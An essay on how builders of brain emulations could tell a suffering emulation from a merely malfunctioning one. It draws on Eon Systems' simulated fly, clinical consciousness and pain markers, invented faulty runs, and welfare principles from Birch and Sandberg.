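In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a simulated fruit fly that walks towards food, stops to clean itself and then eats. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, announced it on the company's behalf as "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy", but did not explain how the company had measured this. A technical account followed two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). The fly works in a loop:

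1. Events in the simulated world activate chosen sensory neurons. Virtual dust, for example, activates touch neurons in the antennae.
2. A published model of the fly's brain, with about 140,000 simple neurons and 50 million synapses, calculates the response.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands out of the brain. Two of them control steering, another controls forward speed, and others start grooming or feeding.
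4. Controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements turn these signals into movements of the body. The movement changes what the fly senses, and the loop repeats every 15 milliseconds.

Andregg wrote that nobody knows what the fly's experience is, but that the company takes the possibility of experience seriously and is working to give it a rich environment, "not just a test box". It is good that a company raised the question this early, but it is hard to see what a rich environment would do for this fly. According to the technical account, the model does not learn, it largely lacks internal states such as hunger, and what it sees has little influence on its behaviour.

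The sharpest criticism from within the field came from the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation. Its *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model produced the behaviour. That model already had routines for walking and grooming, so the brain model only had to switch them on. The body model could also smooth out noisy or badly timed signals, so even random input might make it seem to behave like a fly. The simulated world made the task easier still, because it may have offered only one sensible action at each moment. The glowing neurons in the video came from a separate model of the visual system, which did not steer the fly.

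The company had conceded much of this in its technical account. Its emulation reads only a few of the more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands out of the brain, and the company chose by hand how they affect the body. It does not present the result as proof that wiring alone is enough to recover a fly's behaviour. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, told The Transmitter (*'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*) that the result was "not a full blown copy of a fly". The brain model did determine when the fly turned, groomed or fed, but it is unknown whether a random network would have done as well. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist at the Janelia Research Campus, told the same outlet that the company had not published enough detail for anyone to tell. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reports that the company released the code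 for the brain model, which was already public, but not the code for the link to the body.

An experiment published soon afterwards illustrated the critics' point. In *The digital sphinx*, Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026) connected the wiring of a roundworm's 302 neurons to a simulated fly's body. They randomly connected the body's 148 sensors to the worm's sensory neurons, then trained an artificial network to convert the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements that matched those of real flies. The simulated fly walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. All the learning took place in the added network, and Brunton and colleagues expect that a randomly connected "brain" would have worked just as well.

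Their model differs from Eon's, which used a fly's brain and links chosen by hand, but it shows that a brain model that is entirely wrong can still produce lifelike behaviour. Observers could therefore miss distress if a body trained to walk smoothly kept walking while the brain model was in a state like a seizure. They could also see distress where there was none if a body trained to imitate people in pain grimaced convincingly in response to a signal that had nothing to do with pain.

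#### Later models

Minnick and colleagues' fly, from October 2026, is a much better test of what the wiring contributes. The team used a map that includes the nerve cord, so they could read the activity of the leg motor neurons directly, though a fixed rule still turned it into steps. They also ran the controls that critics of Eon had asked for. The fly reached 95% of the odour sources with the real wiring, 18% with shuffled wiring that kept each neuron's number of connections, and 2% when the team replayed the original leg commands with the senses switched off.

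The brain model still had errors that could not be detected from how often the simulated fly found the odour. Minnick and colleagues also tested 15 pathways outside the body, with pass criteria set in advance, and only seven passed without additions or changes to the test conditions. One of the seven involved a steering neuron. Activating this neuron on one side makes a real fly turn towards that side, but in the model it increased the drive to the legs on that side, which turned the body the other way.

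Shuffled wiring can also be a biased control, because shuffling can add shortcuts between sensing and movement. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (Park, 2026) found that two standard ways of shuffling sent more than 10% of the output from smell neurons directly to neurons that command movement, compared with 0.012% in the real fly. In Park's simulations, adding such shortcuts to the real wiring improved its performance considerably. A shuffled network might therefore match a real one by using shortcuts that real flies almost entirely lack. Minnick's shuffled networks did badly, so shortcuts cannot explain that result, but a tie between shuffled and real wiring in another study could easily mislead.

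Public demonstrations have multiplied faster than controlled tests. After another fly connectome was released in 2026, people posted videos of virtual flies playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the available code and found that most of the demonstrations did not run a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly had trained heavily on a single song and made little use of what it saw. Some people online worried that the flies were being tortured. Mineault replied that virtual fly brains are not conscious, while Andregg had said that nobody knows, and no accepted test could settle the disagreement.

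### Checking that the copy is accurate

The Carboncopies Foundation argues that builders should judge an emulation by whether its internal activity corresponds to the original brain's, both during a task and at rest. Linssen and Koene, who work there, propose two groups of tests for this.

One group compares the activity of the networks, covering how often neurons fire, the intervals between their spikes, how closely they fire in step, and how complex their response to a stimulus is. The other compares the person's abilities and behaviour, using established psychological tests of memory, planning, language and movement, and questions about personal memories.

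The emulation should match the original person's results on these tests, even where the person did badly. If a person had dyslexia, their emulation should have it too. PCI is easier to use as a check on accuracy than as a test for consciousness, because builders don't need a cut-off and only have to compare the emulation's score with the person's score before the scan.

Network tests could detect some errors that have no equivalent in a patient. A simulation advances in small time steps, and if the steps are too long, neurons can begin to fire together for no biological reason. Builders can find such errors by rerunning the same model with shorter steps or more precise numbers and checking whether the activity changes.

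Linssen and Koene acknowledge that a comprehensive set of tests would be necessary but not sufficient. Researchers have not agreed on which tests to include or what scores would be good enough. The network tests would also need far more complete recordings of a human brain than now exist. The Carboncopies Foundation says there is no validated working model of any brain, even one with a few hundred neurons.

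These tests measure how closely an emulation resembles the original. Linssen and Koene assume that a successful emulation would have experiences, so their proposals are not meant to show that it does. A failed test would show that something was wrong with the copy, but not whether the copy was suffering.

### Extending tests beyond people who can report

Researchers developed all the tests in the table on humans, usually starting with people who could say what they felt. Bayne and colleagues stress that any test's specificity depends on the population being tested, and they consider three ways to justify using a test in a new population.

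The simplest way to support a new test is to argue that it is a version of one people already accept. For example, researchers can defend command following in a scanner as a version of command following at the bedside. But this argument works only for populations in which people accept the original test.

Researchers can also appeal to a theory of consciousness, but scientists take at least 22 seriously, and many of these describe the human brain without specifying what would count as equivalent in another system. Relying on a theory also risks circular reasoning, because researchers need tests of consciousness to find out which theory is right. Negro and Mudrik say in *Testing for consciousness beyond consensus cases* that PCI's validity now comes more from its practical success than from the theory that inspired it. That success supports using PCI in patients, but it has all been in human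 brains.

Bayne and colleagues prefer a third approach, which treats consciousness as a natural kind, meaning that conscious beings share some underlying nature that science can discover. It would work in stages:

1. Apply several tests to healthy adults, who can report their experiences, and give most weight to tests that agree with one another.
2. Apply the same tests to a neighbouring group, such as sedated people or patients with brain injuries, and add any new tests that suit them.
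3. See which tests still agree, and revise the confidence placed in each one, including its use in healthy adults.
4. Take the revised set to a more distant group, and repeat.

They compare this with the history of the thermometer. People first judged thermometers by their own sense of hot and cold, then came to trust the instruments enough to correct that sense.

Where emulations would belong in this sequence depends largely on how we measure distance, which Bayne and colleagues leave open. An accurate human emulation would be very close to a healthy adult in its organisation and behaviour, but very far from one in what it is made of.

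Agreement between tests is also less informative in an emulation than in a new animal, where the tests could have disagreed. If the tests agreed in the original brain, they would agree in an accurate emulation whether or not it felt anything. If they disagreed, the most likely explanation would be an error in the copy. The method could help establish which tests work in living creatures, but running those tests on an emulation would add little evidence that software can be conscious.

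#### Starting with animals

Brown, Paul and Birch, in *To test the boundaries of consciousness, study animals*, accept the method but disagree with the order in which groups would be tested. Bayne and colleagues' chart of which tests suit which groups makes most tests seem easier to apply to unresponsive patients, or even to AI, than to many animals. Brown and colleagues ask why it lists PCI as potentially applicable to AI but not to birds. They would include a wide range of animals from the start, because animals move, learn and make choices, and researchers can study many species at different ages.

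They also point out that the chart omits nearly all the tests researchers use on animals. Negro and Mudrik describe several. In one, an animal has to choose between a better reward that comes with a harmful stimulus, such as heat, and a neutral option without it. An animal that weighs the two, instead of always avoiding the heat, is doing more than reacting by reflex. A critic could say that this measures decision-making and not experience. Brown and colleagues reply that PCI has the same problem, since it might be tracking wakefulness or coma as brain states that could occur with or without experience.

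Zanichelli and colleagues recommend perfecting emulations of small organisms before larger mammals, so the first emulations will probably be of animals that cannot follow instructions or understand stories. Builders could fairly easily give a fly emulation a choice between heat and sugar. Tests that involve learning could not be run on Eon's fly, which cannot form long-term memories. Minnick's fly can learn to avoid an odour it used to approach, but this learning became specific to the odour it had smelled only after the team corrected an overactive circuit. Even then, its learning is far simpler than the flexible learning that some researchers regard as a sign of consciousness.

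### Whether an emulation could be aware at all

Functionalists hold that a mental state's role makes it the state it is. They take pain to be roughly the state that injury causes and that makes a creature withdraw, protect the injured part and want the feeling to stop. If they are right, an accurate emulation would contain states with the same roles, so it would feel pain. A marker that tracked pain in the original brain would also track it in the emulation.

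In his best-known argument for a view of this kind, David Chalmers imagines replacing someone's neurons one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. The person's behaviour would not change. If their experience disappeared, it would either vanish suddenly when a single neuron was replaced or fade while they sincerely insisted that nothing was different. Chalmers finds both very implausible, but opponents can accept that either would be strange and still think it possible. Asking the person would not show whether their experience had changed. Negro and Mudrik describe a hypothetical test in which surgeons replace a brain area that processes colour with an equivalent chip and ask whether colours still look the same. If the chip were equivalent, the person would answer "yes" whether or not their experience had changed.

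Mandelbaum (2022), in *Everything and More*, finds functionalism more convincing for some mental states than for others. It is hard to see how something could be a belief if it played none of a belief's part in reasoning and action. It is much less obvious that the experience of seeing green consists entirely of its functional role. Mandelbaum has the same doubt about motivational states. Distress is both an experience and a motivation, so it is among the states where this doubt matters most.

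A functionalist would also be less certain about a faulty emulation than about an accurate one. If the fault resembled a brain injury, a functionalist could interpret the emulation's markers as if they came from a patient with that injury. But if the fault had no biological equivalent, as when long time steps force neurons to fire together, there would be no comparable patient.

Integrated information theory, which inspired PCI, leads to a different conclusion. It identifies consciousness with the structure of causes and effects among a system's physical parts. Giulio Tononi, who proposed the theory, and Christof Koch argued in 2015 that an ordinary computer simulating a human brain would experience next to nothing. The simulated neurons might be richly connected, but the computer's physical parts are transistors, which are connected very differently from neurons. A high PCI in the emulation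 would therefore describe the simulated brain, not the machine. The same emulation might be conscious on hardware whose physical circuits were connected like neurons, even if every output and marker were identical.

The theory is heavily disputed. Scott Aaronson pointed out in 2014 that it assigns a great deal of consciousness to some simple grids of logic gates, and Tononi accepted the conclusion. But the theory shows that someone can, without contradiction, take PCI seriously in patients and reject it in software.

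Biological views hold that consciousness depends on what brains are made of or on the biological processes in them. John Searle compared a simulated mind to a simulated storm, which doesn't make anything wet. Functionalists reply that a simulated calculation really is a calculation, so the question is whether feeling is more like a storm or a calculation. A milder biological view is that brain chemistry matters because of its effects on neurons, in which case an emulation that included those effects might feel something. On Searle's view, adding simulated chemicals would make no difference to whether the emulation felt anything.

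Someone who is unsure which of these views is right can still learn from a test. Suppose this person thinks there is a 50% chance that human markers carry over to emulations and, if the markers do, an 80% chance that a positive result indicates distress. The overall chance of distress is then at least 40%. Better tests could change the 80% but not the 50%, because functionalists and their opponents both expect an accurate emulation to produce exactly the same activity.

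## Telling a suffering emulation from one that is only malfunctioning

An emulation that shows strange activity in a test run could be both malfunctioning and suffering. In people, neuropathic pain comes from damaged or misfiring nerves, sometimes with nothing wrong in the part of the body that hurts, and it can be severe. A fault in an emulation might cause suffering in the same way. A different fault might prevent suffering, for example if the scan missed the connections that carry pain signals.

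Faults could cause other kinds of distress. Linssen and Koene point out that synapses missing from the reconstruction could erase or distort memories, as in amnesia. An emulation that woke without its recent memories might be badly confused. They also suggest that less accurate emulations could be prone to mental disorders, including some not found in nature. Nobody would know what markers to look for in these new disorders.

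Besides finding the fault, the builder needs to know whether the emulation is aware and, if so, whether its experience feels bad.

### Four cases

An emulation may be aware or unaware, and either kind may show activity that looks like pain. The table gives a human example of each case and the readings to expect if the markers work in an emulation as they do in people.

| Case | Human example | Command-following test | PCI | Pain signature | Pain scale |
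|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aware and distressed | Someone awake and in pain during surgery | Positive only if they can manage the task | High | High for pain, often low for fear | High, or zero if paralysed |
| Aware and not distressed | A comfortable patient with locked-in syndrome | Positive only if they can manage the task | High | Low | Low |
| Unaware with pain-like activity | An anaesthetised patient during an incision | Negative | Low | May be high | May be high if the muscles work |
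| Unaware and quiet | The same patient before the incision | Negative | Low | Low | Zero |

Pain-like activity without awareness is probably common during surgery. According to *Preventing pediatric chronic postsurgical pain*, most general anaesthetics make patients unconscious without relieving pain (ketamine does both). *fNIRS brain measures of ongoing nociception during surgical incisions under anesthesia* describes brain responses that coincided with incisions and shrank when patients received fentanyl. The researchers were confident they had measured nociception but were wary of calling it pain, which normally implies conscious experience.

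Different markers can give conflicting results for the same anaesthetised patient. *EEG responses to standardised noxious stimulation during clinical anaesthesia* reports that the usual EEG response to painful electric shocks vanished once patients had received propofol. The drug has no lasting effect on how much pain people report, so pain relief is an unlikely explanation. Earlier work found that signals from harmful stimuli still pass through the spinal cord and activate parts of the brain under deep propofol anaesthesia. A brain scanner might therefore have shown pain-like activity in patients whom a researcher with only the EEG would have classed as unaware and quiet.

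Builders need at least one marker of awareness and one of distress to tell the four cases apart, and either marker can be wrong. Suppose a command-following test detects 38% of aware emulations and a pain signature detects 93% of those in pain. If the two tests erred independently, both would be positive in only about 35% of emulations that were aware and in pain.

### Two faulty runs

The two runs described here are invented. Both are of human emulations with simulated bodies.

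#### An overdriven pain pathway

In the overdriven run, a software error makes the synapses that carry signals of bodily harm into the brain ten times too strong. The scan was also poor, so activity in most of the cortex follows no recognisable pattern. The thalamus and insula keep firing hard, even though nobody is touching the simulated body.

The body pulls its limbs in, grimaces and groans, which is enough to reach the strict cut-off on the NCS-R. The activity would probably score high on the pain signature if compared with the original person's brain at rest, but it would score close to zero if compared with the emulation's own activity a minute earlier, because the fault is always present.

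The command-following, tone and story tests would all be negative, since a cortex in this state could not do the processing they require. PCI would be hard to interpret, because the score would be low if the activity were as uniform as in a seizure, and the pulse might produce no consistent response to measure if the activity were disordered.

The pain scale and the signature suggest that the emulation is suffering, while the negative tests suggest that it is unaware, so one set of results must be misleading. Which set is more likely to be wrong depends partly on whether feeling pain requires an organised cortex. If it does, the emulation is probably unaware, as most patients under anaesthesia are. If deeper structures can produce feelings by themselves, as Panksepp argued, the emulation could be in continuous agony during the run.

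Sandberg discussed a similar case in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*. He said that electrical activity unlike the real animal's would suggest the simulation was "not close at all". He thought the equivalent of an epileptic seizure would also suggest it was probably not conscious, but that this was "getting closer to something that might be worrisome". Human seizures support his caution. People are normally unconscious during a convulsive seizure that involves the whole brain, but a seizure confined to one temporal lobe can cause intense fear while the person remains aware.

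#### No speech or movement

In the silent run, the software sets the output of every motor neuron to zero. The rest of the brain works, and the emulation can hear and feel touch.

The emulation would score zero on every pain scale, whatever it felt. Command-following tests should work, because imagining tennis or trying to move a hand changes activity in areas that the fault does not affect. If the fault had also silenced the motor cortex, the hand test might fail, but imagining a walk through the house could still produce a response. The emulation's PCI should be close to the original person's.

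An emulation that wakes to find it cannot move or speak may be terrified even though nothing hurts. Its pain signature would correctly be low, and a builder could easily mistake that for a sign of comfort.

An emulation might not try to signal, either. *Movements During Intended General Anesthesia and Psychologically Traumatic Accidental Awareness* cites a review of studies that used the isolated forearm technique. Patients did not spontaneously move the unparalysed arm to alert anyone, though some squeezed a hand when asked. Builders who wait for an emulation to attract their attention could therefore miss one that is able to respond.

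The evidence of awareness is much stronger in the silent run, although the overdriven run looks far more alarming. A builder could easily dismiss the silent run as an output bug and restart it without checking.

### Distress signals by design

A simulation can also show signs of distress when it is working as its designer intended. *CyberChild*, a small simulation built by Rodney Cotterill, has some of the needs of a human infant (Cotterill, 2003). It can hear and feel touch, and it has muscles for crying, feeding and controlling its bladder. Its pain receptors respond to a full bladder, an unchanged nappy, or a nearly empty stomach combined with low blood sugar.

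According to *Progress in machine consciousness* (Gamez, 2008), CyberChild can raise a bottle to its mouth, and the milk it drinks restores its blood sugar and later fills its bladder. It counts as dead if its blood sugar reaches zero, and it cannot survive without communicating its state to a human operator.

CyberChild's network has areas named after parts of the brain, such as the amygdala and hippocampus, with connections based on real anatomy. Each area has only about 20 units. CyberChild is not an emulation, because it does not reproduce any particular brain.

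Cotterill hoped to find out which activity accompanies consciousness, and perhaps to produce consciousness. He planned to look for signs of it in CyberChild's behaviour and in CyberChild's ability to acquire new reflexes, which he considered the main evolutionary advantage of being conscious. In 2003 he reported no sign of consciousness so far, but saw no fundamental reason why it could not develop.

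CyberChild's cries are very weak evidence of feeling, because Cotterill chose what would activate its pain receptors and gave the simulation drives to avoid discomfort. An observer who scored the cries as if they came from a baby might still conclude that it was in pain. The cries are not evidence against feeling either, since evolution equipped real babies to cry for much the same reasons. The important question is what happens between the receptor and the cry. It is hard to believe that a few hundred simple units could suffer, though no accepted theory specifies a minimum number.

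Cotterill's interest in new reflexes suggests looking for responses that nobody built in. If CyberChild found its own way of getting help, that would be more informative than crying, although very simple programs can learn too. Builders of an emulation could likewise list any distress signals they had added themselves, such as a scripted grimace, and exclude them from the evidence.

### Checks that would narrow the answer

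Builders can change an emulation in ways that would be impossible or unethical with a patient. Five checks would help separate the four cases. Some are published proposals for patients or for testing an emulation's accuracy. Nobody has yet used the checks to look for distress in an emulation, and the case for doing so is inferred from that work and from studies of people.

#### Run the analysis when nobody gave a command

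*Status: a published proposal for patients, extended here to emulations.*

Young and colleagues' "ghost response check" would work here too. Builders would analyse periods when nobody spoke to the emulation or, for a pain marker, when nothing touched its simulated body.

The recordings should come from the same faulty version in the same state. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that the 2011 spectral test gave no false positives on pure random noise, but its false positives on synthetic EEG increased as the signal's strength fluctuated more. An emulation with strong bursts of activity could therefore produce many false positives even if the test had worked well on a calmer version.

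Randomizing the order of commands also helps. When Gorenshtein and colleagues did this and adjusted the statistics to match, false-call rates in ordinary patients were between 3.6% and 6.0%. However, some analyses then detected fewer simulated responses. For the spectral test, detection fell by 17 to 57 percentage points.

#### Compare with a scrambled network

*Status: comparison with altered models is a published proposal for checking accuracy. Using it to check distress markers is an inference.*

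Linssen and Koene suggest comparing an emulation's test results with those of alternative models. Builders could shuffle the emulation's connections while keeping its neurons and the number of connections each one has, then recalculate the distress marker. If the marker stayed as high, it would probably be measuring something general, such as the total amount of activity, rather than the organisation that the emulation shares with a brain in pain.

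For comparison, researchers can shuffle the labels on a recording, since they can't rewire a person. Gorenshtein and colleagues did this with sessions assembled from 51 healthy volunteers' recordings. The spectral test was positive for all 51 real sessions but also for 14 shuffled ones. The 2026 method was positive for 41 real sessions and 15 shuffled ones.

If scrambling the emulation's wiring made the marker disappear, that would show only that the marker depended on the wiring. It would not show that the emulation was aware, because an anaesthetised patient has intact wiring too. Builders would also need to try several kinds of scrambling, because some can add shortcuts that a real brain lacks.

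#### Block the harmful signals

*Status: simulated painkillers are a published idea for preventing suffering. Using them as a test is an inference.*

Sandberg told Ars Technica that virtual painkillers might work far better than real ones, because "you literally leave out the signals that would correspond to pain". Builders could also leave out those signals to see what else changes.

In healthy people, opioids change activity well beyond the brain areas that first receive signals of harm. *Opioid analgesia alters corticospinal coupling along the descending pain system* reports that remifentanil reduced activity in the insula and part of the frontal lobe compared with saline. A similar change in an emulation would show that its pain circuits responded normally to the drug, but not that it had felt pain, because the opioid fentanyl also reduces the brain's response to an incision in anaesthetised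 patients.

Simulating an opioid would be harder than cutting off the signals, because builders would need to know where the brain's opioid receptors are, and the usual scans do not show this. Builders would also have to put a block in the right place. In the overdriven run, blocking signals from the skin would do nothing because the fault is further along the pathway, so they would have to block the faulty synapses.

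They should then look for changes outside the pain circuits. A slower heart rate would be weak evidence, since anaesthetists use heart rate, blood pressure and sweating to decide how much pain relief to give patients who are already unconscious. An emulation starting to pass command-following tests after failing them all would be more informative. Severe pain can make concentration impossible, and pain relief might restore it.

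But the block might instead have removed electrical noise that was disrupting the cortex, with no pain involved. The builders could then ask the emulation what it remembered. Doctors learned how distressing delirium can be in much the same way, by interviewing patients after they recovered. If the emulation remembered nothing, that would be only weak evidence that it hadn't suffered, because the fault could have prevented memories from forming.

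#### Change the stimulus in steps

*Status: an inference from experiments on people.*

Builders could apply weak, medium and strong stimuli and see whether the response grows. In the overdriven run, the response might stay at its maximum at all three strengths, which would point to a fault in the pathway. But constant pain could produce the same flat response, so that result would not rule out pain.

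A graded response shows that information about the strength of a stimulus is getting through. This can also happen in nociception without felt pain, so a graded response is easy to misread as evidence of feeling. In the remifentanil study, two intensities of heat produced different responses in healthy people's brains and in part of the spinal cord, though few people think the spinal cord feels pain by itself.

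A stronger test would vary what the emulation expects while keeping the stimulus the same. People's pain ratings change with expectation, and a second fMRI signature tracks these changes. An emulation whose response changed in the same way would be doing more than passing on a signal. The test would not work on most existing models, because the emulation must be able to learn what to expect.

Builders could begin by testing the emulation with warmth, light and sound. If it could not distinguish a quiet tone from a loud one, they would have little reason to move on to painful stimuli.

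#### Ask yes-or-no questions

*Status: researchers have done this with patients. Sandberg has suggested asking emulations directly, but reading their answers from imagined movements is an inference.*

The answering code that Monti's patient used could work in the silent run, and builders could read the answers directly from the emulated neurons. As with patients, builders should start with questions whose answers they already know.

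Researchers could then ask about pain, fear, confusion and loneliness separately. They could also restart the emulation from the same saved state and ask each question in opposite forms, such as "Are you in pain?" and "Are you comfortable?" If it answered "yes" to both, its answers would not be reliable.

Of the five checks, only this one could directly reveal distress other than pain. It would be useless in the overdriven run unless blocking the faulty signals restored enough of the cortex for the emulation to understand a question. It would also be useless in an emulation of a mouse or a fly.

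### The probability for one emulation

*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) recommends estimating the probability that an AI system has morally significant interests, using methods like those researchers apply to animals. A worked example shows how much one test could change such an estimate for an emulation.

Suppose a builder thinks there is a 10% chance that a silent, faulty emulation is aware, and then runs a command-following test. Let *p* be the starting probability, *s* the test's sensitivity and *f* its false-positive rate. After a positive result, the probability of awareness is

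*ps* ÷ (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

After a negative result, it is

*p*(1 − *s*) ÷ (*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*))

The table shows the expected test results for 1,000 such emulations, of which 100 are aware. It uses a sensitivity of 38% and false-positive rates of 5% and 23%, all taken from the research on patients.

| | False-positive rate 5% | False-positive rate 23% |
|---|---|---|
| Aware, positive | 38 | 38 |
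| Not aware, positive | 45 | 207 |
| Aware, negative | 62 | 62 |
| Not aware, negative | 855 | 693 |
| Chance of awareness after a positive result | 46% | 16% |
| Chance of awareness after a negative result | 7% | 8% |

A positive result matters a good deal if false positives are rare, but not much if they are common. A negative result makes little difference in either case, so a builder who was worried before getting one should be nearly as worried afterward.

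These figures concern awareness, not distress, and they assume that emulations can feel at all.

The inputs could be far off. The 10% starting probability is invented, and the final probability depends heavily on it. With a false-positive rate of 5%, a positive result would raise a starting probability of 1% to only 7%, but would raise one of 50% to 88%.

Sensitivity would depend on the fault. In the overdriven run it might be close to zero, so a negative result would provide almost no evidence. In the silent run it might be as high as in healthy volunteers. With a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5%, a positive result would raise the probability from 10% to 67%, and a negative one would lower it to about 1%.

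The false-positive rate could also be higher than 23%. Gorenshtein and colleagues found that the 2026 method gave a positive result in 29 of 83 comatose patients (35%) with suppressed (nearly flat) EEG, even though they had been given no command. At that rate, and with a sensitivity of 38%, a positive result would raise the probability of awareness only from 10% to 11%.

Repeating the test would help if the errors were independent. Two positives at the 5% rate would then raise the probability from 10% to about 87%. But a fault that produced one false positive would probably produce another. Restarting from the same saved state with the same inputs and random numbers would give the same result and so add no evidence.

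### Suffering caused by the tests

Some of these checks could hurt the emulation. Suppose builders apply a painful stimulus for ten seconds at each of four strengths, starting from 100 saved states. If the emulation can feel pain, this would cause more than an hour of it in total. Every comparison with a painkiller or a different setting could add more.

Loading an earlier saved state would erase the emulation's memory of the test, but the pain would still have happened. *General Anesthesia* notes that patients who are conscious during surgery rarely remember it, but few people would conclude that their pain did not matter.

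Sandberg told Ars Technica that the rules for animal research are strict about pinching a rat's tail, and asked whether doing it to a simulated rat would be as bad. Live Science quotes him as writing that "the same cruel impulse is present" in both cases. That remark is about the person who pinches, and it could be true even if the simulated rat felt nothing. If the simulated rat can feel, the pinch is also wrong because it hurts, even when the researcher is trying to find out whether the rat feels pain.

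Tests without painful stimuli carry risks too. Repeated commands to move could frighten an emulation that had not realised it was paralysed. A scrambled copy might have experiences of its own, and nobody would know how to recognise them. Any test of the overdriven run would keep the emulation in whatever state the fault had caused, so even playing it a series of tones could prolong its suffering.

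Builders could avoid some of this by first analysing the recordings from the run that raised the concern. They could calculate many of the markers from these recordings without running the emulation again. They could also do the no-command check this way if the recordings included enough time without commands.

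## How to treat an emulation when the tests are inconclusive

A builder could run every available check on a faulty emulation and still not know whether it was suffering. Doctors face similar uncertainty with unresponsive patients, and they still have to decide about pain relief and life support.

### Presuming that a patient is aware

Kate Bainbridge knew what was happening to her and needed pain relief, but her doctors thought she was in a vegetative state and treated her as though she needed none. She also wanted someone to explain what they were doing. She later recovered enough to write about the experience. Birch told her story in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, and called her account "quite harrowing".

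Cases like hers support a rule that Matthew Braddock calls precautionary personhood. As Hawkins explains it, doctors who are unsure whether a patient is conscious should assume that the patient is, because denying moral standing to a conscious person is a worse mistake than granting it to an unconscious one.

Neil Levy and Julian Savulescu have suggested that even if many patients diagnosed as vegetative are really minimally conscious, they may still not be persons in the moral sense. Braddock disputes this, but the case for pain relief doesn't depend on whether these patients are persons. Researchers are expected to spare mice pain, even though few people think mice are persons.

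Birch's own rule concerns experience, not personhood. He wants doctors to assume a realistic possibility that the patient feels something whenever they make an important decision. But in an essay for Oxford University Press (2024), he warns that people can describe almost anything as erring on the side of caution, from a tiny gesture to an outrageously expensive programme, and argues that precautions should be proportionate to the risk.

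Some precautions take almost no effort, such as explaining a procedure to a patient who may not hear it, and they may even help. Hawkins cites studies in which patients who heard relatives' voices or stories from their own lives showed more brain activity and sometimes recovered better.

Presuming awareness does not settle whether to keep someone alive. The parents of Karen Ann Quinlan, who had been diagnosed as vegetative, asked to take her off a ventilator because they feared she was suffering. The New Jersey Supreme Court allowed it in 1976, and Hawkins traces the moral basis of that decision to a neurologist's testimony that she had lost her "cognitive sapient" state. If doctors had presumed that she was aware, the parents would have had a stronger reason to ask for the ventilator's removal, but the court would have had a weaker reason to allow it.

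### Pain relief without proof of pain

Hawkins thinks doctors should strongly consider pain relief for every patient with a disorder of consciousness, including those who fail command-following tests, because the tests miss so many people. Some authors would extend this to palliative sedation, which means making a patient drowsy or unconscious to relieve suffering.

Sedation can interfere with rehabilitation and hide recovery. A patient who is starting to follow commands may be too drowsy to do so during an exam, and the doctors may wrongly conclude that nothing has changed. Hawkins therefore recommends reviewing the decision over time.

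A crude way to compare the two risks is to say that treatment is worthwhile if

*pS* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the patient is in pain, *S* is how bad the untreated pain would be, and *C* is the harm the treatment does, whether or not there is any pain. At a 5% chance of pain, the pain would have to be more than 20 times as bad as the harm from treatment. Severe pain could easily be that much worse than the side effects of a mild painkiller. It is less obvious that it would be 20 times worse than weeks of deep sedation during which the patient might have begun to recover. Nobody can measure *S* or *C* precisely, but the comparison shows why a doctor might reasonably want more evidence before sedating someone than before giving a mild drug.

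### Sandberg's principle of assuming the most

In *Ethics of brain emulations*, Sandberg (2014) proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His principle of assuming the most, quoted in MercatorNet's *What if software could suffer?*, is to assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. He told Ars Technica that this assumption holds unless there is evidence against it.

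The principle requires only what people already owe the original. For a fly that is very little, since even strict laboratory standards place few restrictions on research with invertebrates. For a mouse it depends on the country. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, points out that the US Animal Welfare Act excludes rats and mice, so an emulated mouse given the same legal protection as a real one could have very little.

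A human emulation would be owed much more. Sandberg would give it strict privacy, and would either protect its hardware by law or let the emulation own it, because the hardware is in a sense its body. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?* reports that he also wants emulations to have a good quality of life, and that a virtual world might be too boring for them.

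He also thinks the makers of damaged emulations should look after them. If it would be wrong to let a human patient in the same condition die, he argues, it would be wrong to shut down the emulation. He acknowledges that this could lead to a large number of emulation "patients" that use significant resources, teach researchers nothing and have no realistic chance of a cure.

The principle is hardest to apply to these damaged emulations. Sandberg gives electrical activity unlike the real animal's as an example of evidence against consciousness. But every malfunctioning emulation's activity differs from the original's, so if any difference counted, the principle would protect only emulations that worked. It would be more defensible to count a difference only if a living brain with similar activity would probably be unconscious. Builders could judge that for something like a general seizure,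 but not for a fault that never occurs in nature.

#### Virtual pain relief

Sandberg suggests giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or leaving the pain system out of the model. In principle this avoids the main drawback of treating patients, because software can block a signal without making the whole brain drowsy.

Builders would have to know what to block. Many of the regions that respond to pain also respond to any striking stimulus, so silencing them could impair attention. It might not stop the pain either, since the man who had lost most of his insula, anterior cingulate and amygdala still suffered. Blocking signals from the simulated body would be more selective, but it would not help in the overdriven run.

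Pain relief would also not relieve fear or confusion, so an emulation with its pain circuits silenced might look well cared for if the welfare checklist covered only pain. *Dimensional welfare beyond pain*, a 2026 reply to Birch about animals, argues that legal protection must cover more than pain and proposes assessing experience across five domains.

### What an operator could do

Suppose a test run shows possible signs of distress and the checks do not settle the matter. The operator has at least six options.

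| Action | What is lost if it is suffering | What is lost if it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Pause: stop the computation briefly and keep the current state | Little at first, but the suffering returns if the run resumes unchanged | Some time on the project |
| Store: keep the saved state with no date for resuming | The chance of a better existence, for as long as it stays in storage | Storage costs, and the future of any emulation that was aware and content |
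| Silence pain circuits and keep running | Relief from fear and confusion, and perhaps the only visible signs of distress | Accuracy, since the model no longer works like the original |
| Repair and run again | More suffering during any trial that fails | Effort, and perhaps memories or traits that an aware emulation would have wanted to keep |
| Continue unchanged | More suffering for as long as it runs | Nothing |
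| Delete | Any chance of repair | Evidence about the fault, and the life of any emulation that was aware |

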